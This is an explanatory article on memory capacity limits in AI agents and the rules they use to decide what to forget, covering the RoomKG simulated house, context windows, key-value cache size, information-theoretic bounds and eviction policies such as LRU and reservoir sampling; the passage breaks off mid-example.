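# Memory capacity limits in agents and the policies that decide what to forget

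## What memory capacity is and why a full memory forces a choice

An agent is a program that takes in observations over many steps and acts on them, such as a simulated robot in a house or a language model working through a long software task. Its memory capacity, written K, is the most its memory can hold at one time. K can be measured in items, tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) or bits, and figures in different units cannot be compared directly. When the observations exceed K, the agent has to reject, delete or merge some of them, and its forgetting policy is the rule it uses to do so. This is difficult mostly because the agent usually has to apply the policy before it learns which observations a later question will depend on.

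### A house with 49 rooms

Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment*, built a small simulated world around this difficulty. RoomKG, also called Room Environment v3, is a house of 49 rooms on a 7 by 7 grid. It contains 18 objects that never move, such as a sofa and a floor lamp, and 18 that do, most of which have people's names. Thirty-six inner walls open and close on fixed periodic schedules. Each moving object has its own ranked list of moves, made up of the four compass directions and staying put, and at every step it makes the first move that no wall blocks. Although nothing happens by chance, a rough upper bound on the number of possible states of the house exceeds 6.6 × 10^33, far too many to plan over exactly, and the agent observes only the room it is in.

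A run lasts 100 steps. At each step, the agent receives one question about an object's current location, answers with the name of a room, and then moves to a neighbouring room or stays. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, so the maximum score is 100.

The agent observes three-part facts, such as (sarah, at_location, kitchen). A network of such facts is a knowledge graph, the "KG" in the name. At each step the agent receives five or six facts. One gives its position, four describe what lies to the north, east, south and west, and any others give the locations of objects in the room. The same team later analysed a test run fact by fact in *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026). Of the run's 560 facts, 400 linked a room to a neighbouring room or a wall, 100 gave the agent's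 position, and only 60 gave the location of an object.

The agent in that run had a memory of 128 facts, less than a quarter of the 560 it observed. The 60 sightings of objects would have fitted, but not the whole map, because 49 rooms with four sides each make 196 links even before any wall changes. The agent needs some of the map to plan a route to rooms it has not yet visited. Keeping all 60 sightings would also not be enough to answer the 100 questions reliably, since half of the objects move and a record of Sarah in the kitchen may be wrong a few steps later. Some of the 560 facts are repeats from a second visit to a room, but a repeat can still take up another place in memory. This is because memory in RoomKG can also record when the agent stored each fact, when it last used it and how often, and the same fact with different times can be kept as separate entries.

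### Where real agents run into a limit

Agents that run on language models face several kinds of limits. The most familiar is the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, and some of Anthropic's other models have 200,000. Instructions, earlier messages, images, tool descriptions and the model's own reasoning all count toward this limit, and Anthropic's servers reject a prompt that exceeds it. The response has to fit too, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for the model's output.

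A user can raise this limit only by switching models, and pays for every token in the window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so one request that fills the window costs about $8. Each new turn of a conversation sends the whole history again, and the user pays for it again, but text that the servers have already processed and kept costs only $0.20 per million tokens. Models with the same size of window can have very different prices per token. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists two models with windows of 1,050,000 tokens, one at $8 per million and the other at $2.

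Behind the window lies a physical limit. To produce a new token, a standard language model (a transformer) consults numbers that it computed for every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is now, and a value, which carries what the token contributes. The software keeps these in fast memory on the processor as the key-value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache in bytes as

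2 × L × n × d × s × w

where L is the number of layers in the model, n the number of key-value sets per layer, d the count of numbers in each key or value, s the number of tokens and w the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values both take space. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 80 layers, 8 sets per layer, 128 numbers in each and 2 bytes per number, which comes to 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 GB, and one of a million tokens needs 328 GB, more than four H100 processors with 80 GB each can hold. The six models that Singh compares differ by a factor of up to 12 in bytes per token, but in all of them the cache grows in proportion to the text.

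Raising this limit requires more hardware and leaves less capacity for other users. *VeriCache* (2026) reports that one 80 GB processor running Qwen-32B can hold about 50 requests of 2,000 tokens at once, but only one of 100,000 tokens. Long texts are also slower, because the processor reads the entire cache for each new token. With a long-context version of Llama-3.1-8B, each new token takes about 5 milliseconds at 5,000 tokens of context and about 25 milliseconds at 500,000.

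An external store, such as a database or a folder of notes, lies outside the model. Its limit may be a number of items, like the 128 facts in RoomKG, or a number of bytes on disk. More disk is cheap, but using the stored text takes up room in the context window, because the text has to enter the window before it can affect an answer.

Some networks avoid the growing cache altogether. A linear-attention model keeps a single table of numbers, its state, and folds every token into it. In the simplest version the model multiplies the token's key and value together and adds the result to the table:

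S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t) v(t)ᵀ

The table never grows, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the first, but the associations stored in it overlap and interfere. Other versions fade the old state slightly at each step, or partly erase the value stored for the current key before writing the new one. These update rules are also forgetting policies, built into the network's arithmetic.

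The capacity of a fixed-size state is naturally measured in bits. Zhou (2026) proves in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that no model can combine constant computation per token, a state of constant size, and recall that grows in proportion to the length of the text. The proof works by counting bits. Storing n values, each one of V equally likely possibilities, takes n × log₂ V bits, but a state of m numbers with b bits each holds at most m × b bits. So n cannot go much above m × b / log₂ V, however long the text is and however much the model computes at each step.

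Trained networks stay well below that limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small linear-attention models to recall values that had appeared next to given keys. With 4,096 possible values (12 bits each), the best models recalled roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. A state of 4,096 numbers therefore recalls about 128 pairs, although at 16 bits per number it has enough bits for more than 5,000. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew, so these models, unlike a store that holds exactly 128 facts, have no point at which memory is suddenly full.

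A larger state improves recall, but its size is part of the network's design, so increasing it requires training a new model. State size may not be the first thing to change, because training also affects recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer directly on the recall task, with the same state size as their language models, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Yet a linear-attention model with ordinary language training could not reliably copy text from its own context until it was trained further on copying. A failure to recall something is therefore weak evidence that the memory was too small.

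### Why a large archive leaves the problem in place

Storage is often plentiful. OpenAI, for example, sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can refer to from a user's past chats. But the model works from the text in its window for any one answer, and something has to select that text from the archive. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes for itself on disk, and according to Anthropic's documentation, each session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of them. A note further down stays on disk but doesn't affect the session unless the agent opens the file.

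Filling the window is not a reliable remedy either. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect called "context rot". In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) ran GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, on AppWorld, a set of tasks that an agent completes by operating simulated apps. With its whole history in the window, the agent completed 57.9% of the 57 easiest tasks, compared with 73.7% when it had only its five latest steps and up to 2,048 tokens of older history selected by a small trained program. On the 63 hardest tasks, the agent did better with the full history, completing 31.7% against 14.3%. Plausibly, the extra text was mostly a distraction in the easy tasks, while the hard ones needed more old details than 2,048 tokens could hold. Much stronger models may lose less to distraction, so the exact percentages matter less here than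 the finding that keeping the full history can either help or hurt.

### Four decisions between an observation and an answer

Admission comes first, when the agent decides whether a new observation enters long-term memory. In RoomKG, the facts of the current step sit in a short-term memory, and the agent can keep or drop each one, so six facts allow 2^6 = 64 combinations. Eviction removes a stored item when long-term memory is full, for instance the oldest item or the one the agent has used least. Consolidation replaces several specific records with one that is shorter or more general. Anthropic's "compaction" is a commercial example that summarizes the earlier parts of a conversation so that the conversation can continue past the limit of the context window. Retention is what survives in memory until a question arrives. Selection comes last, when the agent knows the question and chooses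 which of the retained items to answer from.

A mistake in selection is much easier to repair than a mistake in eviction. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, give an example with a memory of three facts:

| Stored fact | Stored at step | Times recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 5 |
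| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 1 |
| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 3 |

Suppose Sarah has in fact moved to the kitchen. When asked where she is, an agent that trusts its newest record answers correctly, but one that trusts its most-recalled record does not. The second agent could still answer correctly next time, since the right fact is in its memory. Then a new observation arrives, and the agent must delete one of its three records to make room. If it deletes the record with the fewest recalls, it loses the fact that Sarah is in the kitchen, and no way of choosing among the remaining records will give the right answer. If it deletes the oldest record, it keeps Sarah's location but loses the record about the lamp. Which loss is worse depends on what the agent is asked later.

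Lia and Mazumder call such decisions "query-blind" and see this as the reason search methods don't carry over to them. A search program ranks documents for a known query, whereas an eviction policy has to act before the query exists. Information may be needed long after the agent receives it. In one of their AppWorld tasks, the agent obtains a credential at step 3 and needs it for a login at step 17. In a conversation from LoCoMo, a set of questions about long, multi-session conversations, a personal detail from turn 5 answers a question more than 400 turns later.

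Deletion from a model's own cache raises the same difficulty. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) defines the ideal reduced cache by how little it changes the model's output for future queries, which the policy does not have when it deletes. The study could compare its estimates with the real queries only after the model had generated its text. In its longest test, with 128K tokens, a budget of 128 positions keeps about 0.1% of the prompt. A model can instead keep the whole cache and read only the parts relevant to the current token. Singh points out that this choice is reversible and saves reading time but frees no memory. An agent that has run out of space must therefore still delete something.

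But query-blindness can be partial. An agent in RoomKG receives the current question with the current observation, and lacks only later questions. A language model that summarizes its history usually has access to the current task. Even an agent that cannot see any future question may have information about past questions. If nearly all of them concerned people and furniture, the wall on the north side of the pantry is probably safer to forget than the position of the sofa.

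### Episodic and semantic memory

Two kinds of content share the same limited space. Episodic memory stores particular events with their times, such as "at step 10 Sarah was in the kitchen". Semantic memory stores general facts not tied to any one event, such as "Sarah is usually in the kitchen". An agent that has seen her there at steps 10, 31 and 58 could replace the three episodic records with the one semantic record, which would free two places but lose the times of the sightings. An earlier agent from 2023, which Kim and colleagues describe as a broader design, had separate episodic and semantic stores beside its short-term memory. Newer RoomKG agents keep one long-term store and attach times to every record, so the boundary is less sharp. For example, "the floor lamp is in the attic" is stored as a dated sighting but stays true for the entire run.

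### Reward and Q-learning

An agent can learn a forgetting policy from results, and in RoomKG it does so by Q-learning. At each step the agent receives a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, the value in the keep-or-drop study by Kim and colleagues, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps ahead adds about 0.36 to the return. Q(M, a) is an estimate of the return if the agent, with memory M, takes action a (such as keeping a certain fact) and chooses the best actions from then on. After each step the agent computes a target, r + γ × max Q(M′, a′), and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new memory state M′. Over many runs, a correct answer at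 step 30 can therefore raise the estimated value of keeping the relevant fact at step 10. During training the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes picks one at random, so that it also learns the value of actions it would otherwise neglect. There are far too many possible memories for a table, so a neural network computes the estimates. The reward is a coarse signal because the agent receives only one per step for its decisions on five or six facts, regardless of which decisions helped.

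## Estimating how many questions a given capacity can answer

An agent's memory capacity limits how many questions it can answer, whichever forgetting policy it uses. Counting bits gives an upper bound on that number. For an agent that stores whole facts, a simpler calculation gives its expected score over a run. Real agents often score well below the upper bound, often for reasons other than memory size.

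### A ceiling from counting bits

Suppose an agent observes N yes/no facts. Each is equally likely to be true or false, and none gives any information about the others. The agent then receives a question about one of them, picked at random. If it has s bits of memory and answers wrongly with probability d, then

s ≥ (1 − H(d)) × N

where H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d) is the binary entropy. This is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a yes/no fact when the best guess at it is wrong with probability d. H is 0 for an agent that never errs, which therefore needs N bits, and 1 for an agent that guesses at random, which needs none.

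The proof uses Fano's inequality, which implies that if the agent answers questions about one fact with error rate d, its memory must carry at least 1 − H(d) bits about that fact. Because the facts are independent, these amounts add up over all N of them, and the total cannot exceed the memory's s bits. The error rate may differ between facts, but because H is concave, unequal rates never need less memory than equal rates with the same average.

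If an agent has 500 bits to store 1,000 random yes-or-no facts, then 1 − H(d) can be at most 0.5, where d is the error rate and H is the binary entropy function. The error rate is therefore at least 0.11, and accuracy is at most about 89%. An agent that stores 500 of the facts verbatim and guesses the rest averages only 75%.

| Bits for 1,000 facts | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy when storing verbatim |
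| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 68% | 55% |
| 250 | 79% | 62.5% |
| 500 | 89% | 75% |
| 750 | 96% | 87.5% |
| 900 | 99% | 95% |

An agent can answer more questions correctly by encoding facts together than by storing some of them as they are. With one bit for every three facts, an agent that stores one fact and guesses the other two averages 67% accuracy. If it instead stores whichever answer is more common among the three, accuracy rises to 75%, because each fact agrees with the majority three times out of four. Codes over longer blocks do better still, and Shannon's rate-distortion theory shows that they can come arbitrarily close to the ceiling, which is 83% in this case. The drawback is that every answer becomes slightly unreliable, whereas an agent with verbatim records knows which facts it has.

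Computer scientists study the same situation as the "index" problem. Alice holds a string of N bits and sends Bob a single message. Bob has the number of one position and must name the bit there. The message corresponds to the agent's memory. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses this equivalence to prove lower bounds on memory. Alice runs an algorithm on the first part of its input and sends the contents of its memory to Bob, who runs it on the rest. *Coloring Graphs with Few Colors in the Streaming Model* (2025) gives the limit for the index problem in the form above.

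*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the problem would be trivial if Bob could write to Alice first. With 1,000 facts, he could send the position of the one he wants in 10 bits, and she could reply with one bit. Alice needs hundreds of bits only because she must write her message without knowing which fact Bob will ask about.

The ceiling also assumes that all facts are equally likely to come up. If nine in ten questions concern the same 100 of the 1,000 facts, an agent that stores only those 100 bits and guesses the rest is right 95% of the time. An agent with 500 bits can't reach that accuracy when the questions are uniform. Knowing what people tend to ask can therefore improve accuracy more than a fivefold increase in memory.

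### Why regularities lower the need

The bound is in bits of information, and a yes/no fact that the agent could partly predict carries less than one bit. If 5% of 1,000 independent facts are true, each carries H(0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits, so about 286 bits are enough in principle to store all of them without error. An agent with no memory can answer 95% of the questions correctly by always answering no.

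RoomKG is an extreme case because nothing in the house happens by chance. A rough bound on the number of possible states is 6.6 × 10^33, and identifying one of them takes only about 112 bits. The positions of the 18 fixed objects take another 101. An agent that already knew how the objects and walls move could answer every later question from these 213 bits, or 27 bytes. The actual agents don't know the rules and see one room at a time, so they store hundreds of sightings.

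Regularity can also reduce the memory needed for random processes. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) considers a source that switches at random between hidden conditions and emits symbols that depend on the current one. If the agent knows the probabilities and every switch is possible, the memory it needs to answer questions about the future within an error ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), however far ahead the questions reach. Small errors in the stored estimate fade as new symbols arrive. But a question with a short answer can still require a large memory. The number of events in the last n steps takes about log₂ n bits to write down, but keeping that number accurate takes on the order of n bits, because the agent has to know at every step whether an event has just dropped out of the window.

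*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) gives a more practical example by testing language models on access logs. Each log records which of six services may write to which of four resources, with grants, withdrawals, group memberships and time windows. Only the current state of these permissions determines whether a service may write now, and the size of that state depends on the number of services and resources, not on the number of events. If expiry dates are left out, each of the 24 service-resource pairs is in one of seven conditions: no record, or a grant or withdrawal by a source of one of three ranks. Groups and windows add 48 yes/no items. The state therefore takes 24 × log₂ 7 + 48, or about 115 bits, for a log of any length.

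A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 can carry 17 bits, so seven tokens could in theory hold the whole state. But writing the state out so that a language model can read it takes about twenty tokens per item, or roughly 1,400 for all 72 items. An agent therefore uses most of its token capacity to make the record readable.

Models judge requests much more accurately from the current state than from the full log. With the log, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, fell from 83% accuracy after 8 events to 48% after 256, where guessing gives 50%. With only the state, it separated permitted from forbidden requests almost perfectly at every length. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, was still 95% accurate with a 256-event log, but at 1,024 events it was 87% accurate with the log and 99% with the state. So the length at which the log becomes a worse memory than the state depends on the model.

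Guo and Guo also asked Qwen2.5-14B to maintain the state itself, as a ledger of at most 256 tokens that it rewrote every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The ledgers had room left, averaging 171 tokens, but only 8 of 80 still mentioned the service and resource in question, because the model had dropped items it judged inactive. In a different test, where Guo and Guo made the store smaller than the state, capacity did explain the result. A simple model of which items the store had evicted predicted accuracy to within 0.02 on average.

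### Language models with a fixed-size state

The ceiling applies directly to networks with a fixed-size state. If a network may err with probability d, Zhou's limit on the number of facts it can recall becomes

n = q / ((1 − d) log₂ V − 1)

where q is the number of bits in the state and V the number of equally likely values per fact. The 1 in the denominator is a rounded-up stand-in for H(d), so the formula is slightly generous. With two possible values the denominator is never positive and the formula gives no limit, so yes/no facts need the sharper version above. Zhou's example is a small two-layer network with 2,048 numbers of 32 bits in its state. With 32 possible values and 90% accuracy, it could recall at most 18,724 facts.

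Trained networks recall far fewer facts than the ceiling allows. Lindqvist and Orvieto found a rule of one pair per 32 numbers of state. Each value held 12 bits, so this is 0.375 bits per number. When they quadrupled the vocabulary, the rule became one pair per 36 numbers. If half of the vocabulary again served as values, each value held 14 bits, which gives 0.39 bits per number. Usable capacity therefore seems nearly constant at about 0.4 bits per number. If the same ratio held for Zhou's network, it would recall about 150 facts, less than one hundredth of the ceiling.

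Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, explain where this kind of behaviour comes from. Mamba is a widely used family of fixed-state models. They found that it stores facts much as a hash table does: it squeezes each key and value into a short random-looking code, adds the codes together in its state, and recovers a value by comparing the question with the stored keys. Different codes overlap slightly, so every additional fact adds noise. For a simplified single-layer model, a vocabulary of V tokens and one question about F facts, the probability of correct recall is approximately

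p = Φ( √(R × D / (F + R)) − √(2 ln V) )

where R is the state dimension, D the embedding dimension and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 facts and 1,024 tokens, this gives about 50% when R and D are both 23 and 99% when both are 49. A state 4.5 times as large thus takes recall from a coin toss to near certainty. Trained models followed the predicted curve closely, and full Mamba models followed it after Koren and colleagues adjusted one constant.

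A model's state can grow without making the network much larger. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) adds a third dimension to the table that serves as the state. Making the state 16 times as large let a small model store roughly 16 times as many pairs, with only 8% more parameters outside the embeddings.

The capacity of a linear-attention network determines how much it recalls, but not which parts. In a copying task, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that six linear-attention variants with equal state sizes recalled about the same total number of tokens. Three copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while two copied the first 16 more accurately. The networks also copied ordinary text more accurately than random tokens, which would be expected if regularities in the text reduce the number of bits to be stored.

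The further training that taught a linear-attention model to copy text also made it worse at predicting text it had not seen before. Before this training, the model copied passages of 2,048 tokens with 56% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for a standard transformer. Afterwards, it copied passages of 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy, but its prediction accuracy had fallen from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Standard transformers avoid a fixed ceiling because their key-value cache grows with the text. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) uses the index problem to show that this growth is unavoidable in general. Alice writes her bits into the values of n tokens, each with d numbers, and gives the tokens nearly perpendicular keys. Bob then uses a query aligned with one key, so almost all of the attention goes to that token and he can read the bit. Any method that reproduces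 the attention output for every possible query, even approximately, therefore needs on the order of n × d bits, if d is not very small compared with log n. Deleting cache entries can work only because real text has structure, for instance because later queries rarely touch most of the tokens.

### Expected accuracy over a run

Many agents store whole facts. For these, one can calculate an expected score from the capacity in items. Suppose that the agent sees one new fact at each step, that facts stay true, and that each question concerns one of the facts seen so far, all equally likely. If the agent keeps the last m facts and doesn't guess, its accuracy at step t is

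min(1, m / t)

because it holds m of the t facts. Adding this up over T steps gives an expected score of m + m(H_T − H_m). Here H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which has nothing to do with the entropy H(d). In a long run, average accuracy is close to (m/T) × (1 + ln(T/m)). An agent that can hold a tenth of the facts answers about 33% of all questions, but only 10% of those at the end. With room for half, the figures are 85% and 50%. The average over a run thus depends heavily on its length, and two agents are comparable only if their runs are equally long.

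Keeping any m different facts would give the same accuracy as keeping the last m. When all facts are equally likely to be asked about and never change, all forgetting policies that avoid duplicates are equally good. The choice of policy matters only when some facts are asked about more often than others, go out of date or follow from other facts.

The formula can be checked against published results. *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent in a simulated room with 64 people. At each of 128 steps, the agent observed where one person had put an object, then answered a question about an object location it had observed. The study is mainly about agents that also learn general knowledge, but one baseline stored only episodic records and evicted the oldest.

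The agent observes the people in a fixed order, so the 64 facts come round twice. During the first m steps it knows every answer, which earns m points. From step m + 1 to step 64 it earns m/t per step, or m(H_64 − H_m) in total. During the last 64 steps it always holds m of 64 facts, which earns another m points. For m up to 64, the expected score is therefore

2m + m(H_64 − H_m)

This formula comes from the derivation above, not from the 2023 paper. It assumes that each person counts as one fact, which stays true until the agent sees that person again, and that questions are equally likely to be about any fact seen so far, including the newest. It also assumes that the agent can answer from the fact in its one short-term slot as well as those in its K long-term places, so m = K + 1, up to a maximum of 64.

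| Long-term capacity K (items) | Formula with m = K + 1 | Measured score (± standard deviation) | Formula with m = K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14.7 | 17.4 ± 1.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 23.6 ± 2.7 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 35.2 | 35.0 ± 2.3 | 32.2 |
| 16 | 56.2 | 56.8 ± 4.1 | 53.8 |
| 32 | 87.6 | 90.6 ± 5.0 | 85.9 |
| 64 | 128 | 128.0 ± 0.0 | 128 |

The formula's predictions are within one standard deviation of the measured score at every capacity except 2, where the prediction is 2.7 points too low for unclear reasons. It is also uncertain whether the short-term slot helped, since the paper's description of how the agent retrieves an answer mentions only the long-term stores. But leaving the slot out of the formula makes the fit worse at every capacity below 64.

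### What more memory buys in RoomKG

RoomKG breaks most of these assumptions because half of the objects move and a question may concern an object the agent has never seen. Kim and colleagues ran four kinds of agent in it, with capacities from 0 to 512 entries. Two store facts as a graph and use fixed rules to answer questions, find unvisited rooms and evict facts. One of these also records times and recall counts. The other two are small neural networks, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) and a transformer, and both keep their most recent observations in a queue.

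The neural agents did better with 0 to 16 entries, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to guesses that happened to earn rewards in training. The graph-based agents moved ahead at 32 entries and continued to improve. At 512 entries, the best agent was the graph-based one with time records, using whichever of 27 combinations of rules had scored best in training. It answered 46.5 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 11.2 for the better neural agent. The agent with time records also beat the plain graph agent at most capacities, although the plain one could fit more facts into the same space.

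The neural agents' failure to use more memory is weak evidence about neural networks in general. All of them trained for 200 runs, whatever their capacity, even though a longer history is harder to learn from. They also had to pick an answer and a movement together, from 49 × 5 = 245 combinations, and a single reward for a correct answer doesn't show whether the movement was good as well. Many of their runs probably failed at exploration. The LSTM stopped finding new rooms around step 30 and the transformer around step 50, and extra capacity cannot help an agent that has stopped seeing anything new. The graph-based agents did not have to learn to explore, because their search for unvisited rooms was built in.

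The test run described earlier produced 560 facts, so an agent with a memory of 512 entries loses very few, but it still misses more than half of the questions. One reason is that the best agent took until step 70 to visit all 49 rooms, and before then it received questions about objects it had not yet found. Moving objects were a bigger problem. They often left a room before the agent arrived, and some appeared in its memory only once.

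A rough estimate separates the two causes. If half of the questions concern fixed objects and the agent discovers rooms at a steady pace until step 70, it knows the location of a fixed object 65% of the time on average, which is worth about 32 of 50 points. The other 14 points must come from the 50 questions about moving objects, so the agent answers fewer than three in ten of those correctly. Better exploration or a way to predict where an object has gone might help, but more capacity would not help with either problem.

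### How accuracy falls with the age of a fact

The expected score of any memory is its accuracy for facts of each age, averaged over the ages that people ask about. A store of the last m facts has perfect accuracy up to age m and zero after that. Other kinds of memory lose facts more gradually.

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, measured this for a memory inside a model's weights. After each conversation session, they trained a small set of additional weights for each user, so that the model would answer without notes in its context window as it would with them. They tested it on simulated conversations of eight users from HaluMem, a set of questions about very long dialogues, with more than 100 sessions per user. They asked each question as soon as it could be answered and then again every 20 sessions. For comparison, the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered by looking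 up the five most relevant notes in a text store.

| Age in sessions | Questions | Weights: correct | Weights: invented | Weights: omitted | Text store: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9% | 33.0% | 7.1% | 47.8% |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0% | 49.8% | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0% | 53.7% | 10.3% | 42.2% |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6% | 57.2% | 9.3% | 42.3% |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4% | 54.7% | 12.9% | 40.1% |

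Most of the loss in the weights happened within the first 20 sessions. When a fact was forgotten, the model usually produced an invented answer rather than "I don't know". The text store lost much less. Part of the decline in both columns may come from the mix of questions, since only those from early sessions can reach a high age. Conversation text kept directly in the context window behaved more like the last-m store, with accuracy staying stable until the relevant session fell out of the window and then collapsing.

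The share of invented answers is somewhat too high because the grading model marked some valid refusals as inventions. Over 100 sessions, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 88.1% on questions about things the user had never mentioned, where the right response is to decline, but fell to zero on questions that required combining several facts. The model still usually declined the first kind of question, but it had lost the facts needed for the second kind and answered as if it still had them.

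Training on each new session probably overwrote what earlier sessions had taught. A shortage of space in the weights is an unlikely explanation. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues varied the rank of the added weights, which determines their number, from 16 to 128, and accuracy stayed between 37.2% and 39.5%, with the best result at rank 64.

Which memory is better depends on which sessions users ask about. Suppose every question concerns either the latest session or one 40 sessions back. By the figures in the table, the weights then do better overall if more than about a third of the questions concern the latest session. Fang and colleagues also combined the two memories, checking each answer from the weights against the text store and writing a new answer if the store did not support it. The combined system scored higher than either memory alone at every age, with 66.1% at age 0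 and 48.4% after 80 sessions.

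## Fixed rules for what to store and what to evict

A fixed rule for forgetting can help only if the questions or the world follow some pattern, and it does harm when the pattern breaks. Most of these rules come from computer caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of data from a larger, slower store.

### What each rule deletes

| Rule | What the agent deletes when memory is full | When this works well |
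| --- | --- | --- |
| FIFO | The item it stored earliest | Old facts go out of date, or questions mostly concern recent events |
| LRU | The item it has gone longest without using | Facts that were useful lately will soon be useful again |
| LFU | The item it has used least often | The same few facts stay in demand for the whole run |
| Random eviction | Any item, with equal probability | The agent cannot tell which facts matter |
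| Importance score | The item with the lowest score, usually per token | The score predicts what questions will need |
| Pinning | Any item except the pinned ones, chosen by another rule | Someone can name the vital facts in advance |
| Reservoir sampling | A random item, but the agent admits new items less and less often | Old and new facts matter equally |

To choose what to evict, FIFO needs only the order of arrival, LRU needs the time of each item's last use, and LFU needs a count of each item's uses. One of the RoomKG agents that Kim and colleagues tested stores facts without times or counts, so it has nothing to rank them by and evicts at random.

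Random eviction favours recent facts. In a full memory with K places, each new arrival deletes a given item with probability 1/K, so the item survives j arrivals with probability (1 − 1/K)^j. With 128 places, half of the stored facts are gone after about 88 more arrivals. If the agent observes 560 facts, as in the RoomKG test run, a fact stored at the start has a 3.4% chance of surviving to the end.

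An importance score combines several signals. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, uses

importance = α × type + β × recency + γ × frequency

where "type" is a fixed weight for the kind of memory, such as a task or a social fact, and α, β and γ set the balance. The agent divides this by the item's length in tokens and deletes the items with the lowest result. The division matters when the capacity is in tokens. A 500-token record with a score of 10 takes up as much room as ten 50-token records with a score of 2 each, which are worth 20 together. The agent should give up the long record, although its own score is higher.

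Alqithami also offers a proof that LRU is the best rule if all items have the same size and starting value, and the usefulness of each fades exponentially with time since its last use. If one item starts out ten times as valuable as another, it can still be the more useful of the two even if the agent used it less recently, but LRU would delete it first.

Pinning is the simplest way to protect an item, but an agent with 128 places and 100 pinned facts has only 28 places for everything else.

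### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling gives every item the agent has seen the same chance of being in memory, however long ago the agent saw it. The agent stores the first K items. After that, it stores the nth item with probability K/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored item.

After n items, the agent holds each of them with probability K/n. This is clearly true when n = K, because it has stored everything. Suppose it is true after n − 1 items, so that each is in memory with probability K/(n − 1). The new item enters with probability K/n. An older item leaves only if the new one enters and the agent happens to pick that older item for deletion, which has probability K/n × 1/K = 1/n. It therefore stays with probability (n − 1)/n, and

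K/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = K/n

so the claim also holds after n items, and by induction for every later n. In the example with 128 places and 560 facts, every fact has a 22.9% chance of surviving, including those from the beginning.

No rule for storing whole facts can give a better guarantee than reservoir sampling. Whichever fact a question concerns, the agent has it with probability K/n, provided that whoever asks doesn't know the agent's random choices. The probabilities for all n facts can add up to at most K, so under any rule at least one fact has a probability of K/n or less. But reservoir sampling gains nothing if the questions follow a pattern.

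Replay buffers in machine learning store past experience so that a network can train on it again. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing agent used a first-in, first-out (FIFO) buffer that kept its latest million experiences. FIFO suits an agent whose behaviour keeps improving, since old experience comes from a policy it no longer follows. Reservoir sampling is better when training needs an even sample of the whole past. Neural fictitious self-play, a 2016 method for games such as poker, uses it because the network has to learn the average of all its past strategies.

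Reservoir sampling also helps networks that learn several tasks in sequence. After ten tasks with 10,000 examples each, a FIFO buffer with 1,000 places contains only examples from the last task, and a network that trains on it tends to forget the other nine. A reservoir of the same size contains about 100 examples from each task. It can still miss rare examples. If one kind of example occurs only 100 times among the 100,000, the reservoir holds one of them on average and has a 37% chance of holding none.

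### Sarah, the kitchen and the floor lamp

The earlier example with three facts from Kim and colleagues also records when the agent last used each one, which LRU needs to know. At step 12, the memory is full:

| Fact | Stored at step | Last used at step | Times recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 9 | 3 |

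When a new observation arrives, LFU deletes the kitchen record, while FIFO and LRU delete the lamp record. If Sarah has moved to the kitchen, the best record to delete is the outdated one about the living room. None of the three rules deletes it, because they rank records by time or use and don't check for contradictions.

The rule for answering also affects what the agent forgets, because answering from a record counts as using it. Suppose that Sarah is in the kitchen, that the agent answers one question about her at step 12, and that it then stores two new facts about other things. It has to delete two records:

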